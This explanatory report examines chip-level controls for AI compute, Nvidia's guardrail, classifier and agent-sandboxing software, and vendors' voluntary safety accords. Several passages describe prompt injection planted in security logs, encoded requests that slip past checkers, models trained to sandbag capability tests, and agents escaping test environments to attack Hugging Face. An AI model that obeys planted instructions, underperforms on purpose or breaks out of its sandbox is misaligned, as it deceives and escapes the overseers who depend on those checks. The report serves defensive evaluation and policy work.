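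Ansari cites one proposal to limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Suppose that limit applies to the whole pod, and several pods are training the 100-billion-weight model together. At two bytes per weight, the gradient (the list of adjustments to the weights) is 200 gigabytes, which would take 200 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte per second. It would take less than a second inside an H100 server, where the links carry up to 900 gigabytes per second. The pods would normally exchange gradients at every training step, and a step may last only several seconds, so they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

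The limit becomes much weaker if the pods exchange data less often. INTELLECT-1 was trained on computers in several countries that synchronised once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 200-second transfer would add only about 9 per cent to the training time. Such methods had produced models of up to 10 billion weights by the time of the studies Ansari cites, and it was unclear whether they could keep up with the largest training runs. If they can, a cap set for ordinary training could become useless.

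A linking limit could also be easier to defeat by tampering than other mechanisms. An attacker has to unlock every chip to evade licensing, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips might be enough to evade a linking limit, because they could carry averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate.

A fixed set of GPUs also has to cope with hardware failures. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a rack of 72 GPUs would have a GPU failure about every six weeks. Some of those GPUs would need replacing, so the set would need a secure way to accept new ones, which an attacker could try to exploit.

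### A second processor in a sealed box

Licences and linking limits each enforce one rule, while *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, are meant to enforce rules written later. The original proposal, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the check without destroying the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

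Petrie and colleagues put the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip called the *guarantee processor*. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block it, or sign statements about it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

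Suppose several governments agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁵ operations until the model has been tested for knowledge of biological weapons. The guarantee processors would count operations and pass on receipts as the run proceeds. Near the limit, they would check for a signed result showing that the test ran on these weights inside sealed hardware and that the score was acceptable. They would block further training if there was no such result. The governments would not see the weights or the training data.

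Writing the test is the difficult part. A developer could train the model to do badly on it, which Petrie and colleagues regard as an open problem. They also acknowledge that a chip can't detect whether someone searching a program for security flaws plans to repair them or exploit them.

The hardware requirements are also demanding. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor needs reliable access to measurements of the AI chip, enough speed to run the checks and a clock that the owner can't alter. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor. A B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, so the enclosure would have to let out a lot of heat while keeping people out.

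Petrie and colleagues gave up the original idea of chips that enforce the rules by themselves and never report to anyone, judging it probably infeasible for early versions. Nobody could justify that much trust in an untested device, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally and would need a register of the chips' owners and locations. The design might also block any chip that hadn't installed new firmware for, say, three months. That would keep the chips' security up to date, but it would let whoever signs the updates stop the chips by withholding new ones.

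### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari's ratings use a four-point scale. "Deployable" covers working systems, "near-term" means ordinary engineering would be enough, "needs research" means plausible but without a working prototype, and "speculative" means little more than a concept.

| Mechanism | State of development | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operators' usage records | In use, mainly for billing | Deployable |
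| Software that recognises AI training | Tested in research, without evasion | Deployable where operators cooperate |
| Signed operation counts from chips | Unprotected counters exist; the rest is a design | Needs research |
| Offline licensing | A design for AI chips; similar licences unlock features on Intel processors | Needs research |
| Limits on linked chips | Designs | Near-term outside the chip, speculative on it |
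| Flexible guarantees | A design; researchers have prototyped private model tests on existing chips | Needs research |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | A concept | Speculative |

O'Gara and colleagues are similarly cautious, though they don't grade the mechanisms. Their paper came from an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and it lists unsolved problems for every mechanism. They call research on licensing AI hardware "nascent". They prefer methods that can run on existing chips, because a redesign could take years to reach production. A 2024 RAND report, which both papers draw on, concluded that more research was needed to keep such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chips.

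Petrie was more optimistic in 2024. He estimated that firmware-based licensing could be ready within a year, even for H100s already sold, because those chips already reject altered or outdated firmware. Their assessments differ partly because Petrie accepted that a well-equipped attacker might unlock some chips, while Ansari's rating requires protection that a regulator could depend on.

One of Ansari's reasons for caution is out of date. In April 2026 he wrote, citing a source from a year earlier, that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet work across several chips. Nvidia's newer systems can protect several chips at once. This helps with signed reports, and an adjustable cap would also need encrypted links. It doesn't protect a chip from an owner who can attack it in a laboratory.

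Ansari argues that limits built into chips may not have to be tamper-proof. A company trying to avoid paperwork will mostly attack the software. A well-funded criminal group might tamper with some chips, and a government could edit a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. He therefore proposes the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that cheating should leave evidence. This standard suits limits on training, where a cheater would need something like 10,000 chips, much better than limits on inference, since one unlocked chip can run a stolen model.

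### "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

At the end of July 2025, soon after the US let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. The regulator was concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia replied the following week with a blog post in English and Chinese.

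David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the post and used the denial as its title. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a report that the post seemed aimed at US lawmakers, who had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. Reber was therefore addressing both Chinese officials who suspected that Nvidia's chips contained hidden controls and American politicians who wanted such controls added.

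Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts monitoring software that customers choose to use, but calls a hardwired control "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Its argument against *secret* backdoors is easy to accept, but doesn't apply to the proposals above, which are public. Its objection to controls that users can't override still needs an answer, because a licence would be outside the buyer's control even if the buyer knew about it and accepted it.

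### Would the controls make chips less secure?

Reber's main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to decrypt anything the chip encrypted, and researchers soon found serious flaws. He argues that any built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit.

The designs above support him on this. Petrie warns in a later paper that a thief with the licensing keys could unlock every chip, and that an attacker who destroyed all copies of the keys would disable the chips permanently. He proposes backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several organisations must cooperate to sign a licence. These measures reduce the danger, but needing a new licence every few days still gives a data centre a way to fail that an ordinary one doesn't have.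 Vendors' code also has flaws, and Nvidia disclosed 114 of them in a single day.

However, Nvidia's chips already depend on a secret of this kind, the key that signs their firmware. Customers accept the risk because they need security fixes and can decide when to install them. Licensing would take away that choice, because a chip would eventually stop working if the customer did nothing.

Narrower functions would answer much of the objection. An intruder might make a chip that can only report its operation count give a false number or leak information, but couldn't use the reporting function to turn the chip off. Vendors could also confine the controls to data-centre chips. Reber lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the uses of Nvidia's GPUs, but most of these don't need the chips that train large models. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI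 chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023.

### Who would hold the key?

*Resourced Authority* argues that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority, whatever the official rules say. If the US government held the key, it could switch off a foreign company's data centre during a trade dispute. For this reason, Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political rather than technical. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often suggested as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of governments and can't turn off their reactors.

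O'Gara and colleagues warn that detailed information about chip use could also help a government watch its own citizens or obstruct legitimate businesses. The blog struct (2024) compares the proposals to digital rights management, which stops people from copying films they have bought. In both cases, the device enforces someone else's rules against its owner.

Supporters usually respond by proposing joint control. Petrie's firmware design could require signatures from, for example, two-thirds of a group of regulators. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a majority of participating states might have to approve any change to the rules. This would make it harder for one government to act alone, but nobody has worked out who would choose the signatories or what would happen to the chips if the signatories failed to agree. Joint control would also do little for countries outside the group, and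 those that import their chips are the most likely to be left out.

Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be fully open source, so that buyers can look for backdoors and other hidden functions themselves. It could perhaps be based on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two published designs for roots of trust. Buyers would also have to take apart a random sample of finished chips to make sure that the factory had followed the design. An open design would have been a better reply to the Chinese regulator than a denial, because the regulator could have checked it.

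Using the hardware only for reporting avoids most of the danger of coercion. Petrie and colleagues argue that reporting alone would give governments no new coercive power, since they would still have to act through courts, inspections or trade rules. Surveillance remains a danger, although receipts that show only whether a model passed a threshold would limit it.

### What about chips already sold?

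Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Vendors would keep selling ordinary chips in the meantime. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, capacity without the controls would be about six times today's after 18 months and nearly 120 times after four years. Growth may well slow down, but a delay in development could still leave much more capacity without the controls.

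Old chips will gradually matter less at the frontier, because the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, but they will still be able to train models above the EU's threshold and run stolen models. Nvidia shipped enough chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone to build almost 300 clusters like the one in the example.

New firmware could add licensing to some of these chips, but only if their owners install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. That might persuade a large cloud company, but a smuggler has no warranty to lose and would keep the old firmware.

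### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Reber warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". As with location checks, foreign customers might turn to Huawei, and if only Nvidia added the controls, they could also buy from AMD or Google. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival country's chip industry, while very loose ones are easy to evade. Controls built into chips might have a similar effect. They also depend on advanced chip production staying concentrated in a few companies, and that may change before the controls are ready.

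Vendors could make the controls more attractive by offering something in return. CNAS (2024) recommends that the US exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. Buyers in a restricted country would then choose between a controlled Nvidia chip and no Nvidia chip, and many might accept the controls. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes introducing such conditions in stages, because location checks could start soon while other mechanisms may need years of research.

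There is little direct evidence of how buyers would respond, since no vendor has offered a licensed AI chip. The H20 episode suggests that leaving the controls out doesn't guarantee trust, because Chinese regulators questioned the chip even though Nvidia said it had no tracking or disabling functions.

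## What safety software do hardware vendors supply?

Nvidia opposes controls that its customers can't override, but it gives away a good deal of optional safety software. This includes *guardrails* (software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those that break a policy), models that label unsafe text, datasets for training such models, and a tool that tests models for known weaknesses. In September 2026 it added a platform for controlling agents. Unlike a chip, these tools can evaluate the content of a model's inputs and outputs, or its actions.

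### Why a chip maker gives software away

Nvidia says it favours open tools because they are easier for many people to inspect, test and improve. It gave this reason in July 2026 in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which describes a group of companies developing shared defences for agents. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) write in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which sets out Nvidia's policy on risky models, that because the company publishes open models, it is committed to publishing tools for using them safely.

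Nvidia also has commercial reasons to supply safety software. When Nvidia (2026) launched its agent platform, it compared agents to the early internet, where encryption and isolated browser tabs gave people enough confidence to shop online. If worries about safety stop a bank from using agents, Nvidia loses the sale of the chips that would have run them.

Safety checks also need computing power, so even free safety software can increase demand for chips. Suppose the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier examples reads a question of 100 tokens and writes an answer of 1,000. At two operations per weight per token, that takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A separate checking model with 8 billion weights reads the question first, and later the question and answer together, for a total of 1,200 tokens. This adds about 1.9 × 10¹³ operations, or 9 per cent. If the deployer uses the large model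 to check itself instead, the total more than doubles.

### One request through NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is Nvidia's open-source framework for connecting a model to a series of checks, which Nvidia calls *rails*. The deployer chooses the checks and writes the rules. Suppose an insurer uses it for a chatbot, and a customer asks whether her policy covers storm damage. With every type of rail that Simkin and colleagues describe switched on, the request goes through five stages:

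1. An *input rail* checks the question. It can reject the question, in which case the model never receives it, or edit it, for example by masking a bank account number.
2. A *dialog rail* determines what happens next. The system might pass the question to the model, send a prepared reply, or decline a question that has nothing to do with insurance.
3. If the chatbot looks up the customer's policy, a *retrieval rail* checks the passages it finds and can remove or edit them.
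4. If the chatbot uses a tool, such as a claims database, an *execution rail* checks what goes into the tool and what comes out.
5. The model writes its answer, and an *output rail* checks it before the customer sees it. The rail can block the answer or delete part of it, such as another customer's address.

The framework relies on other programs to judge the text. The insurer could use Microsoft's Presidio to find personal data, and Meta's Llama Guard or one of Nvidia's own models to find unsafe content. It could also ask a general language model whether the text breaks the rules.

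### How much do the checks catch, and how long do they take?

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these methods in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. They work for Clone Systems, a company in Cyprus, and the University of Thessaly. They tested the method on an assistant that reads computer logs for a security team. Attackers can write text into those logs, so the assistant may read instructions planted by the people it is meant to catch.

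Koutidis and colleagues hid 200 harmful requests in log entries and added 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without guardrails, a model with 14 billion weights found 25 per cent of the harmful requests when asked to spot them. With NeMo Guardrails, it found 94.5 per cent and wrongly blocked one ordinary line. The guardrails used the same model to check the log entries, so the improvement came from giving it a separate task with more specific instructions. They call this guardrail setup the default configuration, but they had adapted its wording to security logs.

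Because attacks are rare, most alarms could be false even at the false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If 100 of a million log lines contained attacks, the system would catch about 95 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Ordinary log lines are also probably easier to recognise as harmless than people's questions, which can be ambiguous. The checker missed 10 of the 50 requests taken from HarmBench, a published collection, because their harmful intent was less obvious.

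The main drawback was delay, with the median time per request rising from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. For a request that passes every check, the model must run three times in sequence to check the input, generate the answer and check the output. A blocked request needs only one run and took about half a second. The team used an Apple M4 Max computer. A data-centre GPU would be much faster but would still need three runs instead of one. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable when a person reviews each action anyway, but too long for something like a login.

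They also tried screening requests with a smaller model and running the full checks only on those it flagged as suspicious. This cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58 per cent. When the full system rechecked the requests that the small model had labelled harmless, detection returned to 95 per cent, but the average request then needed 3.64 model runs, more than with the full checks alone.

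Small models trained for checking avoid much of this delay. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an average delay of 22 milliseconds on a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power accelerator found in many laptops and phones. Its classifier missed 6 of 369 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless texts. The test texts came from the subject area the classifier was built for, which gave it an advantage. A general model without that training wrongly flagged 85 of the same 238 texts.

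In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) predict that a chip from their start-up, Exstill, will check a text in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than Nvidia's B300. Exstill hasn't made the chip yet, so its speed is an estimate. But they measured the B300's speed, and the ratio implies that the B300 takes less than 40 milliseconds. So the 14 seconds in the security-log test reflect that test's set-up, and guardrails can be much faster.

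### Nvidia's models for labelling unsafe text

Nvidia releases its own checking models under the name Nemotron. The main one has 8 billion weights and is a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It labels questions and answers as safe or unsafe and names the type of danger. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) also describes a model half that size, based on Google's Gemma 3, which lets deployers supply their own safety policy. A games company could use it to allow violent stories that a school would forbid.

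*CultureGuard* (2025) explains how Nvidia produced the training data for the larger model. The dataset has 386,000 samples in nine languages, adapted to different cultures. Nvidia published it, so other developers can use it to train competing models. In Nvidia's tests, the model's multilingual score was 31 per cent higher than its predecessor's and 1.28 per cent higher than that of PolyGuard, a model from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2.

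PolyGuard came out ahead in an outside test, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 checking models using 1,993 questions in English and Chinese. The researchers work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, both in Saudi Arabia. They also tested the models on answers and on *reasoning traces*, the working notes that some models write before they answer. In one example, a model refused to explain how to get a banned item past airport security but had already described how in its notes.

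The table gives *F1 scores*, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe texts that the model catches. If 90 per cent of a model's alarms are correct and it catches 82 per cent of unsafe texts, its F1 score is about 86.

| Checking model | Developer | Questions | Reasoning traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
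| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Alibaba | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| GPTSafeGuard 20B | OpenAI | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Nvidia | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Google | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| Average of all 18 | | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

Nvidia's model scores well above average, but it ranks only eighth on questions, fifth on reasoning traces and ninth on answers. The test may favour some rivals, such as PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard. Both are built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and one of the three AI models that voted on the correct labels was also a Qwen model, so they may share some of its judgements. Neither this test nor Nvidia's own is enough to show which model is better.

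The models also make different kinds of mistakes. Nvidia's model misses unsafe text considerably more often than it raises false alarms, while Google's ShieldGemma does the opposite. The developer of a children's app might prefer false alarms, but the insurer in the earlier example might not. Wu and colleagues describe an error in which GPTSafeGuard wrongly classified general information about investment products as harmful financial advice, and an insurer's chatbot would get requests for similar information every day.

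Nvidia's model had more trouble naming the type of danger. When Wu and colleagues asked it to sort questions into their nine risk categories, it scored 27.1, against 62.3 for GPTSafeGuard. This matters if the deployer wants to respond to each type differently, for example by sending someone who mentions suicide to a helpline but blocking a request for malware.

All 18 models did badly when the harmful request was encoded. Nvidia's score on such questions fell to 28.6. The checker in the security-log test caught all 15 encoded requests, perhaps because it was instructed to look for them. Fifteen examples are too few to show that this would work generally.

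Nvidia's model scored 90.1 on Chinese questions and 84.7 on English ones. Of the 18 models tested, 17 did better in Chinese, so the Chinese questions may have been easier. Wu and colleagues tested only these two languages, so their results don't confirm Nvidia's claims about other languages.

### Scanning for weaknesses with garak

Deployers can also look for weaknesses before they put a model into service. Nvidia runs and supports garak, an open-source scanner that tries many known attacks on a model and reports which ones work. Volunteers contribute new attacks. According to Simkin and colleagues, a garak scan is one of Nvidia's highest priorities before it releases its own models.

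Nvidia has also used garak to measure the effect of its "safety recipe", a set of tools and steps for making open models safer. The share of garak's tests on which a model does better than average rose from 56 to 63 per cent, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The gain is modest, and Nvidia measured it with its own scanner. A model that does better than average isn't necessarily safe, because the average model may be easy to attack. A scan also can't find a weakness that nobody has written a test for.

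Nvidia publishes a *model card* for each of its models that describes what the model is for, its known limitations, and the results of Nvidia's internal risk assessments. The cards are especially useful for models that people can download, because Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce the risks of those models itself. But Nvidia writes the cards for its own models, so a deployer with a risky application still needs to do its own tests.

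### A platform for agents

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two parts. OpenShell runs each agent in an isolated software environment, limits what it can access and records what it does. Sentry, an optional addition, monitors agents from a separate Nvidia chip and can stop one that exceeds its limits.

The launch followed several incidents in which agents broke out of test environments. In the best-known case, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, said the platform "could have stopped the breach" if leading developers had been using it to test their models (Chan and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue*). Nvidia offered no test to support this claim, and no outside test of the platform seems to have been published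 by early December 2026.

Nvidia said that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce, were working with the platform at launch (Mascellino, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). "Working with" could mean anything from a trial to daily use. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google were not among the listed partners. All three had disclosed security incidents involving AI in the preceding months.

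### What do other vendors supply?

Google also publishes checking models, though its ShieldGemma models did poorly in the outside test. None of the 18 models in that test came from AMD, Intel or Qualcomm. Intel has published a small model that detects toxic prompts and has contributed guardrail components to the Open Platform for Enterprise AI, an open-source project. AMD and Qualcomm have concentrated on software that helps developers run models on their chips, including other companies' checking models. All three sell laptop processors with NPUs, so a small classifier like the one in *COGNIT-Guard* could one day check text on a user's machine without sending it to a data centre.

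Hardware vendors also take part in shared benchmarks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that includes Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, is best known for its MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware, but it also runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. Version 1.0 of AILuminate mainly grades how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to hazardous prompts. Simkin and colleagues describe the benchmark more generously, as one of the few designed to assess the risks of the most advanced models, and say it covers fairness, explainability and resistance to attack.

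A shared benchmark is valuable because Nvidia otherwise often tests its models with its own tools. Nvidia also influences other people's tests. Wu and colleagues list its Aegis dataset among the existing benchmarks for checking models, and Nvidia has also trained such models on Aegis data. A model trained on data similar to the test is likely to do better on the test than in everyday use.

AILuminate grades models, not chips, so a vendor that sells only chips gets no score. Nvidia has more at stake because it releases its own language models. Simkin and colleagues point out that benchmarks go out of date and can miss failures that occur only in particular situations, so Nvidia also uses *red teaming*, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

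### Does the software tie customers to Nvidia?

Nvidia's CUDA software already keeps many customers on its chips, and safety software could have the same effect. A bank that had built its approval procedures around Nvidia's guardrails might hesitate to buy from AMD if it had to redo those procedures.

The evidence suggests that most of these tools are not tied to Nvidia's hardware. Koutidis and colleagues ran NeMo Guardrails on an Apple chip, with Microsoft's Phi-4 as the model. The Nemotron checking models are built on Meta's and Google's open models, which run on many companies' hardware. OpenShell has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, so anyone may use it, change it or include it in a product. Nvidia says that developers can extend OpenShell to Arm and Intel processors, although this wording suggests that some of the work remains.

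Sentry needs Nvidia's BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's network traffic, so a customer can move OpenShell to another vendor's machine but not Sentry. Sentry is optional, but if regulators or insurers came to expect monitoring from a separate chip, and only Nvidia offered it, Sentry would become a strong reason to buy Nvidia hardware. AMD and Intel could prevent that by offering their own versions, especially if all the vendors agreed on a common standard.

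Relying on one company's code is also a security risk, even when the licence is open. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, notes that in 2025 the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that could let a program escape its isolated environment. He argues that a flaw like this endangers the whole industry because so many AI systems use Nvidia's software. Safety software can have flaws too, and in November 2026 an OpenShell update replaced third-party components that had known vulnerabilities. Open code at least lets people outside Nvidia look for such problems.

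### Why the deployer still decides

The open licences make it easy to leave Nvidia, but they also mean Nvidia can't make anyone use the software. The insurer decides whether to install guardrails, which checks to run and how many false alarms to accept. Koutidis and colleagues note that a single configuration change turns their guardrails on. Turning them off should be about as easy, and a deployer whose customers were waiting 14 seconds for an answer would be tempted to do it.

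Nvidia could make guardrails a condition of sale, much as it plans to require Fleet Intelligence from cloud companies abroad. Attestation could show that a server had loaded the approved guardrail program. But the deployer would still write the rules, and a program with very permissive rules would block almost nothing. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, raised a similar problem when he called the agent platform a "step in the right direction" but asked what a good security policy for it would be. Nvidia can't fully answer that for its customers, because it doesn't know what each agent needs to do. An agent that pays invoices needs access to a bank account, while one that summarises medical papers doesn't.

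Model developers who run their models on their own servers have more control than Nvidia does, because every request has to pass through the checks they choose. They lose that control when they publish the weights. Nvidia likewise can only recommend guardrails to people who download its open models. Someone who has stolen a model to misuse it has no reason to install guardrails.

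## What have hardware vendors promised, and does their business support it?

Nvidia can only recommend its safety software to others, but it has also made promises about its own conduct. It joined a set of voluntary commitments under President Biden in 2023, and Jensen Huang signed another set with President Trump in 2026. Almost all of these commitments are about models, although Nvidia earns its money from chips.

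### From Washington to Seoul

Amazon, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the White House commitments in July 2023, and Nvidia followed in September with seven others, including IBM and Adobe. In Nvidia's own account, *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, Finkle lists three of the eight promises: to test AI products before releasing them, to protect models against hackers and dishonest employees, and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

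The White House asked for these steps while it worked on regulation. Nvidia seemed to accept that regulation would follow. On the day the company joined, its chief scientist, Bill Dally, suggested to the Senate that regulators have a natural role in making sure exceptionally large new models are safe.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Samsung, Google and Amazon, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nvidia joined later. A *frontier* model is, loosely, one of the most capable of its time. The companies agreed to publish a policy for managing severe risks, to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This last promise is stricter than anything in the White House commitments, though each company chooses its own thresholds.

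In December 2024, Huawei and sixteen other Chinese companies made comparable promises through a Chinese industry alliance, including to test models with red teams and to be more open about what the models can do. AMD and Intel joined none of these agreements.

Nvidia attended a White House meeting in August 2026 that produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The government did not publish the framework's rules, so outsiders can't check whether a company follows them.

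### The accord of 29 September 2026

The newest promise is a two-page document with two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes the text at length, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI. Huang signed the document, as did leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Later lists of signatories name SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

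Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep the models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
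4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

The accord itself had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

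| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

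A company could meet the second deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is only an aim. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the audit arrangements and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells assessments of this kind, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the question is fair because each audited company picks and pays its own auditor.

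Nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

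The promises may still have some indirect force. After the midterm elections in November, the law firm WilmerHale predicted more congressional oversight of AI. It advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure these match what they tell Congress and regulators (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A company that promised to hire an auditor would have trouble explaining at a hearing why it failed to do so.

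### Which promises concern chips?

None of the accord's four layers mentions chips. The layers cover how Google trains and runs Gemini, but not how it designs TPUs or whom it sells them to. Nvidia could keep every promise in the accord and still leave a dangerous flaw in its drivers unfixed or sell servers to a smuggler's shell company.

The promise on Finkle's list most closely related to hardware is to protect models against hackers and insiders. Confidential computing can help a developer do that. But Nvidia, like the other companies, promised to protect its own models, not to build chips that protect everyone else's. The promise also means little for the models Nvidia publishes, since anyone may copy them.

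Vendors can help with the accord in a similar way. Attestation would help the external auditors, and a separate monitoring chip would support the internal controls. Nvidia sells products for both purposes, but no vendor has promised in the accord to supply them.

A vendor could easily make a specific promise about its chips, such as to publish the share that silently corrupt data or to fix critical firmware flaws within a fixed number of days. Customers could check whether it kept either promise, whereas a promise of "robust internal controls" is too vague to check.

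### How Nvidia rates its own products

Nvidia's policy on risky models, written by Simkin and colleagues and in force since August 2025, is much more detailed than the accord. Nvidia first scores each AI product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three scores becomes the product's *model risk* (MR) level, which determines who has to approve the product.

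| Level | What would put a product there | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Detecting objects; use in retail or entertainment | Engineers record the test results |
| MR2 | Generating text; use in finance or education | Engineers record the test results |
| MR3 | Discovering molecules; use in healthcare or politics | Engineers record results and safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | Identifying people from their bodies; use in defence | The head of the business unit approves a detailed assessment |
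| MR5 | A wide range of undefined abilities; an agent that acts without the user's approval | An independent committee approves a detailed assessment |

A program that drafts letters for insurers would be rated MR2, because it generates text and is used in finance. If Nvidia turned it into an agent that paid claims without human approval, its autonomy alone would raise the rating to MR5.

Simkin and colleagues consider these criteria a better guide to risk than the amount of computation used in training. Their view is reasonable, because knowing how much computation went into training tells us little about how people will use a model. It also suits the commercial interests of a company that sells computation.

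The approval rules are weaker than they first appear. The only example of an "independent committee" that Simkin and colleagues give is Nvidia's own AI ethics committee. Nvidia can also lower a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it for a well-defined use and using technical controls to restrict it to that use. Approval then passes from the committee to the head of a business unit, who presumably has sales targets. The restriction may work on a service that Nvidia runs, but someone who downloads the weights can usually remove it. The accord's external auditor and board committee are stricter as written.

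### Recalculating Nvidia's example

For products that need a detailed assessment, Nvidia scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = likelihood × severity × observability

In more detail:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". Each of the other four factors can be 0.5, 1 or 2, and a higher number is always worse. A hazard scores 0.5 for detectability if it is easy to detect, 1 if it is hard to detect, and 2 if it comes from a latent (hidden) fault. The highest possible risk is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

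Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who tricks a model into writing disinformation. They score this hazard at 49 at first and at 5 after Nvidia adds three safeguards.

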